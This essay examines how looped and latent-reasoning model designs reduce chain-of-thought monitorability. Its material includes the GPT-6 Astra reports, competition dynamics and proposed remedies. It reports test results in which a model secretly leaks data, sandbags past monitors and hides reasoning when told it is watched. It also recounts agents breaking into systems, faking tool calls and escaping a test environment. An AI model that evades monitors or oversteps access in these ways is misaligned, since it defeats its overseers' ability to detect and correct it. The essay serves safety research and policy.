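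A developer could in principle apply the same reward to a looped model, since it still writes a chain of thought. The reward would encourage the model to write down more of what influenced its output. But the model still wouldn't need to write this down to produce the output, so later training that favoured speed or concealment could undo the gain. Coconut would need a different method, because it has no written reasoning to reward.

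## How far open publication carried these designs into products

Outside developers have published latent-reasoning designs, consistent with premise 2, and companies have begun to sell looped models, which is part of the prediction in premise 4. The argument that the norm is moot also depends on the publications having helped bring about the products, which is hard to establish. The most prominent company that appears to have adopted looping is OpenAI, which signed the EU code and employed six of the 2025 position paper's authors.

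### Publishing, releasing and deploying

A paper works as a recipe for other developers only if it explains how to train the model and what went wrong along the way, as well as describing the method. The technical report on Nanbeige4.2-3B, the small looped model that Wang and colleagues compared with ordinary ones, comes close to doing this. Raschka summarises its developers' findings in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. They got better results from training a looped model from scratch than from converting an ordinary one. A third pass through the layers brought small gains but slowed training and made it less stable. Sharing attention data between passes halved the memory that data took up but made the model worse. A competitor who reads this can skip some expensive experiments.

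Released weights let others run a model, modify it or build it into a product without knowing how to train one. They also help safety researchers. Wang and colleagues could measure how extra loops affected written reasoning only because ByteDance had released Ouro.

A deployed product shows that a design works at full scale and at a price customers will pay. It may reveal very little about how to build the design, since customers who use a closed model over the internet can't see how many layers it has. OpenAI has also hidden its models' chains of thought from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. According to Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, it did this mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning itself, and secondarily to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs.

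### The report about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to the story, a technique that improved the model's performance also meant it would reveal less of its thinking. Hashim writes that an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping.

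Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). No such redline appears in the position paper, the Frontier Model Forum's brief or the EU code. Adler was describing an expectation that many safety researchers shared, and Hashim reports that some of them object to any step that weakens monitorability, however small.

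Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, soon replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

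If the figure is right, Astra is far from the designs that worry safety researchers most, such as those that feed hidden states back without limit. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot convert the ratio into a number of layers. Pachocki's statement also covered only OpenAI's models at the time. A developer that trains a model with varying loop counts, as Huginn's developers did, can later run it at a greater depth by changing one setting.

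Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm that Astra used looping, but it is Kahn's paraphrase. About a week after the release, Raschka still called looping in Astra an officially unconfirmed rumour, though he thought it highly likely. He pointed out that OpenAI could also have doubled GPT-4's depth by adding ordinary layers.

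Some coverage went further than the evidence. Kahn wrote that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 wrote in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) that Astra's thinking had become completely invisible. However, Astra does write a chain of thought, and OpenAI published extracts from it on the day of the release.

### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

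OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and to developers through its own, Microsoft's and Amazon's services. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the announcement, lists a decrease in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details and compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

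OpenAI's main tests used a second model as a monitor. The monitor's score, called g-mean², is the share of misbehaviour it caught multiplied by the share of harmless cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Unlike the MonitorBench score that Wang and colleagues used, g-mean² falls when a monitor raises false alarms.

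Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needed. On three tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length. It remained on two others, including a set of health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced the model's answers. On those questions, Astra's chain of thought gave a justification that seemed independent of the patient's opinion.

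Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but this was not always a good sign. In one test, the researchers told both models to leak confidential figures secretly, and both succeeded. Astra usually hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding the leak, not because it tried less hard.

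Astra also had much more control over what it wrote. In one example, the researchers told it not to think about a trivia question in its chain of thought. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The table includes results from OpenAI and from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model separately.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
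| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate underperformance that a chain-of-thought monitor caught, when told to evade detection (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Astra's time horizon of 30.9 minutes is within the range that Gould and colleagues considered plausible in *Think Fast*. The UK institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

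In another test, OpenAI's researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. The monitor reading Astra's chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring. When the researchers told Astra about the monitoring, it wrote much less reasoning, even though they had not asked it to hide anything, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

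Astra could not hide long reasoning, as the argument from necessity predicts. OpenAI gave it programming work along with a secret mathematics problem that normally took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of these problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected this.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its alignment tests suggested the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but did not state the limit.

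### Whether looping made Astra harder to monitor

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not specifically account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. This does not settle whether those changes helped improve Astra's ability to reason without a chain of thought. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to both abilities in its launch announcement, and its November study linked some architectural changes to better reasoning without a chain of thought.

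The company told Axios that it had not set out to make Astra write less (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Like Wang and colleagues, Raschka thinks that a more capable model may not need to write as much. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, and he doubts that anyone finds Sol much less interpretable for using fewer.

This explanation is plausible, but shorter text can leave a monitor with too little evidence even when the cause is harmless. OpenAI's results connect much of Astra's lower monitorability with short or empty chains of thought.

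Pachocki gave his own explanation on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*. He describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how well alignment carries over to new situations, and says that the company can rely on it less and less. Pachocki gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself free of training pressure.
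- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing anything.

Looping is not among the reasons. The third reason fits the evidence that a model's capability without chain of thought rises as its perplexity falls. But OpenAI has an interest in an explanation that does not involve a design decision, and outsiders cannot check the one it gave. OpenAI could train a smaller model with and without loops, compare their monitorability and publish the results. Redwood Research has proposed that companies regularly disclose externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. Such disclosures would at least establish whether Astra has loops and how many.

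| Claim about Astra | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source; OpenAI has not denied it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, in public |
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, with published test results |
| Looping made it harder to monitor | The Information; OpenAI points to other causes |

### Adoption by a company inside the norm

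If the anonymous source is right, the first leading commercial model to use loops was Astra, released by OpenAI, a company that had accepted the norm and whose chief scientist had co-written the position paper 14 months earlier. No developer outside the norm is known to have had a looped flagship on the market at the time. This would not fit the argument that the norm is moot because developers who never accepted it will force the others to follow.

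Looped models would have attracted OpenAI for their performance and cost. Kahn writes that many business customers were complaining about their AI bills, and that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That range is hard to reconcile with *SMELT*'s matched comparison. Raschka reports that the looped models there needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. Even the smaller saving would be valuable to a company that spends billions on computing.

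OpenAI did some of what the position paper had recommended. It tested Astra's monitorability, published unfavourable results in the system card and, according to Kahn, limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. It could do all of this without giving up the technique.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications.

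The alarm was greater because in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and outside investigators had worked out what happened partly by reading the agents' chains of thought. Greenblatt told Gizmodo that a lack of those transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal" than the break-in.

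### What followed in China

News of Astra's reported design reached Chinese developers quickly. Two days after The Information's story, 新智元 explained that OpenAI had not invented looping and described two earlier papers, one of them by Saunshi and colleagues at Google. The article also described a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, evidently Huginn, and credited it with the performance of a 50-billion-parameter model, which was a large exaggeration judging by Huginn's MMLU score. Later in September, 机器之心 published a translation of Raschka's long explainer as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. It covered the Universal Transformer, Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B.

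SenseTime released its looped model on 17 November, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, less than 12 weeks after the first report about Astra. Z.ai has cited performance as the reason for its choice and reported that looping shortened the chain of thought. Neither company is known to have commented on how this affects monitorability.

Chinese coverage treated hidden reasoning as a selling point. Sina's promotional article of 26 November, which came from 新智元, says the most exciting thing about looping is that a model can keep more of its thinking in its own "brain". The same outlet's September article had presented the loss of visibility as a trade-off for Astra's performance.

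Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 as a product before releasing its weights. It described the architecture at launch, but Sina's article three days later did not report a release of the weights. Other developers could therefore read an outline of the method and try the service, but could not yet modify the model. SenseTime had published its weights and code immediately.

Some Chinese work on looping predates the news about Astra. On 16 June 2026, the start-up FaceMind submitted a paper on looped world models, which predict how an environment will change. Its founder, Lu Hongyuan, says he began exploring looped designs around 2022, but the only source for this is Sina's article promoting the company. In November, FaceMind published a report called *General Looped Model* and soon withdrew it without a detailed explanation.

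| Date | Design | What became available |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Universal Transformer | Method |
| December 2024 | Coconut | Method and code |
| February 2025 | Huginn | Method, weights, code and data |
| October 2025 | Ouro | Method and weights |
| June 2026 | FaceMind's looped world models | Method |
| July 2026 | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Method and weights |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Product, reportedly looped |
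| 17 November 2026 | SenseNova Loop-9B | Weights and code |
| 20 November 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini | Weights |
| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Product and outline of the method |

### What publication caused

Publication clearly led to more research, because each team could start from what earlier teams had made public. Raschka notes, for example, that Ouro's exit gate builds on the Universal Transformer's halting mechanism. Some of Huginn's developers later converted existing models into looped ones, and at least one of those conversions runs on software written for Huginn.

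The evidence that publication influenced OpenAI is much weaker. The company has not named any paper as the source of Astra's design or confirmed that the design is looped. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote *Universal Transformers*, later joined OpenAI, but nothing public indicates that he brought looping into Astra, and by 2026 any researcher in the field could have known the idea.

OpenAI could also have arrived at looping without recent papers. Recurrent neural networks, which language researchers used before transformers, also reuse the same layers, though from one word to the next rather than several times on the same word. Pachocki mentions that OpenAI's early work on scaling up such networks was a precursor to its GPT models. A team with that background might well think of reusing a transformer's layers, particularly once the cost of larger models became a problem.

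The case for some influence is a little stronger for Z.ai. According to Maier, it chose conversion because looped models trained from the start had a weak record, so it evidently drew on earlier results, whether published or its own. It did not simply copy the latest public method, since it used both conversion and shared attention data between passes, which had worked less well for Nanbeige's developers.

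It seems likely that at least some of the looped-model projects at Z.ai, SenseTime and Thinking Machines were already under way in September. The three companies released their models in the same week, and Z.ai had to develop the gate for GLM-5.4 and test the design at several sizes. Z.ai could instead have started after the news about Astra and imitated it for commercial reasons, since converting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. Even if the projects were already under way, Astra may have encouraged the companies to finish them, use looping in more important products or advertise it more prominently.

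Papers and products probably reinforced each other. Looping had been public since 2018 without reaching a flagship model, so publication alone did not lead companies to adopt it. The report about Astra suggested that a leading company considered the method worthwhile, and competitors could find the technical details in papers and released models. Without those, they would have had to work out the design from a one-line description in the press. A well-funded laboratory could probably have done so, but it would have taken longer.

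Researchers at Google and Microsoft also published work on these designs, so the public knowledge did not come only from outside developers. If ByteDance and the university groups had published nothing, other developers would have lacked Ouro's and Huginn's weights and much practical advice, but they would still have had the basic idea.

Coconut's developers also published their method and code, but two years later no company is known to have put continuous thoughts into a commercial language model. Developers have so far adopted looping, which they can add to an existing model at modest cost and which still lets the model reason in writing. Premise 4 is therefore true of models that loop a few times, both inside and outside the norm, but not of designs that would replace written reasoning.

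## Whether developers outside the norm defeat its purpose

Whether the norm is moot depends on what "moot" means. It could mean any of four things:

- The norm cannot bind outsiders.
- It no longer covers the systems that matter.
- Companies that follow it lose too much business to those that don't.
- Models will outgrow written reasoning whatever anyone signs.

These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

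### The norm cannot bind outsiders

A voluntary norm does not bind developers that never agreed to it, such as Meta and ByteDance. That would make the norm pointless only if protection required every developer to take part, which is nearly the case for some harms. For example, if one company's unmonitored model copied itself to computers around the world, good monitoring at every other company would not remove the copies.

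Partial coverage would still make such a disaster less likely. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 10%. If monitoring halves the risk at six of them, the chance falls to about 7%, compared with about 5% if it halves the risk at all ten.

The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that monitorable reasoning is useful even if some developers don't follow the norm. Investigators could read the reasoning of the OpenAI agents involved, regardless of what outside developers were doing. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 blog post that collects much of the debate, quotes Ryan Greenblatt on how these agents faked tool calls, the commands that an agent sends to other software. Greenblatt argued that agents able to reason at length in hidden states could have used such fakes to build an elaborate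 false story, with no sign of it in their written reasoning.

### Whether the norm still covers the systems that matter

The best argument for this claim is that outsiders are catching up. Z.ai has put a loop into its flagship model and plans to release the weights, which anyone could then run. Even if outsiders stay behind, that only postpones the problem, because dangerous abilities that a leading company's model has this year may appear in an open model later.

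However, the systems that have caused the most trouble so far belong to companies inside the norm. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) list several incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on other organisations' servers and gave the police a false tip. Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment run by an outside party, then got into several companies' systems.

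The list probably exaggerates the difference, since companies that look for and report incidents will appear on it more often. An outside developer with poor monitoring could have had incidents that nobody noticed. But a norm that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still covers systems that matter.

The public never uses some of the most important systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal, and they also gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own computers. Leading companies can run their strongest models internally before anyone outside has a comparable one, so good oversight inside a few companies covers much of the risk even when many others are building models.

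Someone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model to misuse it can run it without a monitor, so the norm never offered much protection against such people. A latent design does more harm to a hospital or bank that runs an open model and wants to know what the model is doing.

The claim is therefore false at present. It would become true if a developer outside the norm took the lead, or if outsiders' weaker models became capable of the same serious harms and nobody could oversee them.

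### Whether followers can afford the norm

After the news about Astra, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin warned that other companies would probably find the same technique soon and might put efficiency ahead of monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues more generally that if greater hidden depth works better, a low depth is unlikely to last, because every company will be tempted to use a little more depth than its rivals.

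The best reply is that companies also need oversight for their own sake. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because a small amount of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model. He adds that careless developers would face the same bottleneck, because customers would not want an unreliable system.

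#### Illustration: when restraint pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows what separates these two views. A developer and its rival each choose whether to adopt a latent design. Adopting brings a gain g, from lower costs or better performance, and a loss c, because the developer can no longer oversee its model as well. If the developer abstains and its rival adopts, it loses m in sales. Compared with a world in which both abstain, the developer therefore gets:

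- g − c if it adopts
- 0 if both abstain
- −m if it alone abstains

The developer does better to abstain if c is greater than g when the rival abstains, or greater than g + m when the rival adopts. In the table, g is 10 and m is 6.

| Loss of oversight, c | If the rival abstains | If the rival adopts |
|---:|---|---|
| 20 | Abstain (0 beats −10) | Abstain (−6 beats −10) |
| 12 | Abstain (0 beats −2) | Adopt (−2 beats −6) |
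| 4 | Adopt (6 beats 0) | Adopt (6 beats −6) |

With a loss of 20, the developer holds back whatever the rival does. Carroll's argument would imply this result for a design that destroyed monitoring. With a loss of 4, the developer adopts the design even without competition. Running some layers twice may be an example of this second case, since it brings a useful gain and has done little measurable damage to written reasoning.

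The race that people fear happens at 12, where each company would rather that both abstained but adopts if it expects the other to. A rival's choice matters less if the rival sells to different customers or has a much weaker product. If m were 1 instead of 6, the developer would abstain at 12 even if its rival adopted. Developers outside the norm therefore put pressure on companies that follow it only to the extent that they take business from them.

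A penalty p for adopting makes restraint the better choice even when a rival adopts, provided c + p is greater than g + m. If the loss c is 12, any penalty above 4 is enough, but if c is 4, the penalty has to be above 12. If a government applies the penalty to every company that sells in its market, outsiders have to pay it too, and some may stay away, which would also reduce m.

A reporting duty works by changing what companies believe about each other. Suppose the developer thinks its rival will adopt with probability q. Abstaining then leaves it worse off by 6q on average, and adopting at a loss of 12 leaves it worse off by 2, so it abstains if q is below one third. Verified reports that lowered q from a half to a fifth would change its decision from adopting to abstaining. But if the reports showed that the rival had already adopted, the developer would adopt too, so reporting helps most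 before a race has begun.

Rumours can also raise q, which is why OpenAI's staff responded quickly in September. Carroll wrote that a race caused by a false belief that OpenAI used neuralese would be "incredibly stupid". Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth may have calmed some rivals, but they had no way to check it.

The model leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. A company that counts only its own loss of oversight will adopt some designs that are bad for society, even without a rival. Nobody has measured g, c or m for a real latent design, so the illustration shows what the argument about competition depends on, but not which row a company is in.

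### Whether progress overtakes the norm

This claim has the best evidence of the four. OpenAI's November study linked better pretraining to better reasoning without a chain of thought, and the link does not depend on a latent-reasoning architecture. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

The UK AI Security Institute had described the wider problem in May. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Latent reasoning is one of them, and the experts disagreed about whether it would become dominant. Others include models recognising when someone is testing them and models storing memories as numbers instead of text. The institute judged that newer methods, such as reading a model's internal states, were not yet mature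 enough to make up for the losses.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called protecting written reasoning worthwhile but argued that, because it is fragile, any long-term strategy that depends on it will fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool should not be abandoned early just because it will eventually fail, especially when nothing can replace it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth but was worried about a gradual move towards many loops.

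Achiam is right that a safety plan for the next decade cannot rest on written reasoning alone, but Shavit is right that this is no reason to give up written reasoning now. How long it will remain monitorable is uncertain. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that if rising capability is the only cause of the decline in monitorability, chain-of-thought monitoring is unlikely to survive another year without active improvement.

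According to the same post, this is probably not the only cause. The post estimates that Astra's general ability alone would suggest a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, well below the UK institute's estimate of about 30 minutes, though the institute's figure may be inflated. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, also reported that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in earlier models. If something in the training is responsible, OpenAI may be able to reverse part of the change, and the company says it is looking into this.

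Progress could therefore make written reasoning much less useful, but outside developers would not be to blame. Part of the norm would still be useful. Under it, developers are expected to test and report monitorability as well as preserve it, and a company could learn from the test results that it can no longer rely on the text.

### Whether to restrain publication

If published designs help others build models that are harder to monitor, one response is to publish less. Achiam called for similar restraint in news reports about frontier methods. He argued that disclosing how companies train or run their best models spreads capabilities faster, and that only an extraordinary public interest can justify it.

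Papers give much more detail than news reports, and one of them may have influenced Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that The Information traced OpenAI's technique at least partly to a published paper. It also quotes The Information's report that the 2025 position paper had referred to work on a similar technique. Korbak and colleagues cited only Coconut and Huginn as examples of latent reasoning, so that work was presumably Huginn's. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this, but it is the most direct sign so far that a university group's publication influenced a leading product.

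However, outside researchers need open models such as Ouro to study how latent reasoning affects monitoring, because they cannot run the same experiments on OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning, so outside researchers cannot measure what it can do without a chain of thought.

Published training methods are useful in the same way. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reviews how developers trained open models, in order to work out which practices might affect the chains of thought of frontier models. The researchers who developed methods for repairing written reasoning also worked on open models.

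Looping has been public since 2018, and several working models can be downloaded, so banning further papers on looping with two or three passes would hide little. Nobody has published a way to make continuous thoughts work in a very large model. A detailed recipe for that could do far more damage to monitoring, so the case for withholding it is much stronger.

A funder or conference could also attach a condition to publication instead of preventing it. For example, it could require anyone who presents a new reasoning architecture to report the architecture's opaque serial depth and test how well a monitor can follow its reasoning. That would take a university group a little work, and developers who learn how to build the architecture would also learn how hard it is to monitor.

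### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

Companies can tell the public how much hidden reasoning their models allow without explaining how to build them. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that they do this in three ways.

It asks them to report regularly on their architectures and suggests opaque serial depth as the measure. A report would give the rough spread of depths across all the company's near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. It would include internal prototypes, partly because a company can abandon a design more easily early on. It should also cover whether agents communicate or share memories through hidden states.

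An outside evaluator would verify the report without needing to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to tell the evaluator if the company had misled it. A secretive company would find this easier to agree to, but the check would be weaker than an inspection because it depends on employees who know the facts and are willing to speak.

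The proposal also asks companies to share what they know about the monitorability of these models, perhaps every six months. In a typical stress test, researchers would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then see whether it could complete the side task without the monitor detecting it. They would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. The training matters because without it a model might deliberately hide its ability. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets.

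Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers a threat to monitorability, what evidence would show that such a design was acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research would also like to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers each company devotes to these designs.

In the illustration, such reports would mainly affect q, the probability that a rival adopts. They would have been useful in September, when the public had only an anonymous source and Pachocki's reply. But the proposal doesn't limit depth, so a company could report a very deep model and still comply fully.

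It would also reach few outsiders. A university group's models are normally too weak to count as near-frontier. A company that releases its weights could ignore the request, but anyone could then calculate the depth of its models. The proposal already relies on such calculations, because companies would be asked to apply their methods to open models and publish the results as a reference. The least visible outsider would be a company that kept both its weights and architecture secret.

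### Legal duties and agreements

A law can bind companies that never accepted the norm. O'Keefe and Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo expect monitoring to become more important for public safety as people use AI where more is at stake.

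LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Requiring developers to keep chains of thought would help investigators, but a model that reasoned entirely in hidden states would produce none. To cover such models, lawmakers would have to set a more general requirement, such as storing enough information for an investigator to reconstruct how the system came to act as it did.

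The policy writer Dean Ball wants legislation to establish regular audits of leading AI companies. He compared the arguments about Astra on social media to arguing about a public company's finances without audited accounts. *Astra is hard to monitor* agrees that such legislation would be the best solution, but adds that governments do not yet have the institutions for it and that voluntary steps will have to come first.

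A duty on deployment would apply to any company that offers its model in the country imposing the duty, wherever the company is based, so it is one of the few remedies that could bind Z.ai or ByteDance directly. It would not cover what those companies sell elsewhere or use internally. It also would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released them as a product.

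Companies could instead agree on limits among themselves. Korbak wrote that he would "love frontier labs to coordinate" on a commitment never to train a frontier-scale recurrent model, and the safety researcher Jasmine Wang called for a standard across several laboratories. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that, for legal reasons, companies might make separate public commitments that are technically not an agreement. It does not specify the legal reasons, but competition law is the obvious concern when rivals agree to limit their products.

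Such commitments could be conditional, so that each company stays below a certain depth as long as the others do. This suits the middle row of the illustration, where companies want to abstain only if the others do too. However, a single outsider exceeding that depth could release every company from its commitment. To avoid this, companies could make the condition depend only on near-frontier developers, so that a small university model would not count. They would also need verified reports to know whether the condition still held.

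Pachocki would go further and make companies' voluntary safety policies widely mandated standards for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. An international agreement could apply to an open-weight company abroad through its own government, if that government joined and enforced the rules. Such an agreement could in principle cover training as well as sales, which no single country can do for companies beyond its borders.

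### Cheap technical methods

Developers outside the norm may also adopt a method voluntarily if it takes little extra work or compute. One candidate is the training that Anwar and colleagues used to restore shortened chains of thought. It needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor, and it reuses the practice answers that a common type of reinforcement learning already generates.

For each question, the model produces several attempts, each with its own reasoning and answer. The reward measures how much better an answer fits its own reasoning than the reasoning from all the attempts:

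reward = (1 / answer length) × [log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer | each attempt's reasoning))]

Suppose the model makes two attempts, each with a one-token answer. If the first answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If it has a probability of 0.8 after both, the reward is zero, because its own reasoning made it no more likely than the other attempt's did. A second part of the training discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, and so from inventing a private code.

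Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheating before the training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model only for writing more, to about the same length, raised detection to just 3.9%. But the monitor still missed most of the cheating, and the method restored less on competition mathematics than on science questions.

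*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a method that does the opposite of looping. The model learns to stop at an earlier layer when the next token is easy to predict, which leaves fewer layers for hidden reasoning and should push more of it into text. The method would also save computation, so a developer with no interest in safety might still want it.

The results so far are modest. At the preferred setting, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped early on 47% of its tokens but skipped only 6.4% of its layer computations overall, and its coherence score fell from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. A more aggressive setting skipped 22.4%, but coherence fell to 1.1. The developers have not yet shown that the text becomes a better account of the model's reasoning, and they warn that the model might write filler to gain time.

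Methods like these could make readable reasoning take less compute, which would reduce the gain from switching to a latent design, or they could reduce the loss of oversight in looped models that still produce text. Developers can still choose not to use them.

### Whom each remedy reaches

| Remedy | University group | Open-weight company abroad | Person who downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
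| Conditions set by a funder or conference | Yes | Only if it submits work there | No |
| Redwood Research's reporting proposal | No, its models are usually too weak | Only if it volunteers, but others can measure its models | No |
| Legal duty on deployment | Rarely, since it publishes research | Yes, in countries where it offers the model | Only if they offer a service, and private use is hard to police |
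| Conditional commitments by companies | No | Only if it joins | No |
| International agreement | Through its government, if the rules cover research | Through its government | Hardly at all |
| Training for monitorability | Free to use it | Free to use it | Free to use it or undo it |

A deployment duty or an international agreement could bind the open-weight company, which is the developer outside the norm most likely to build a powerful latent-reasoning model. The university group mostly spreads knowledge, so conditions on publication suit it better than rules about products.

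Nobody can reliably enforce rules on a person running a downloaded model at home. Any rule meant to protect against that use has to apply before the weights are released, because the developer cannot recall them afterwards. An assessment before release would have to cover what other people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, as well as how well the developer could monitor it.
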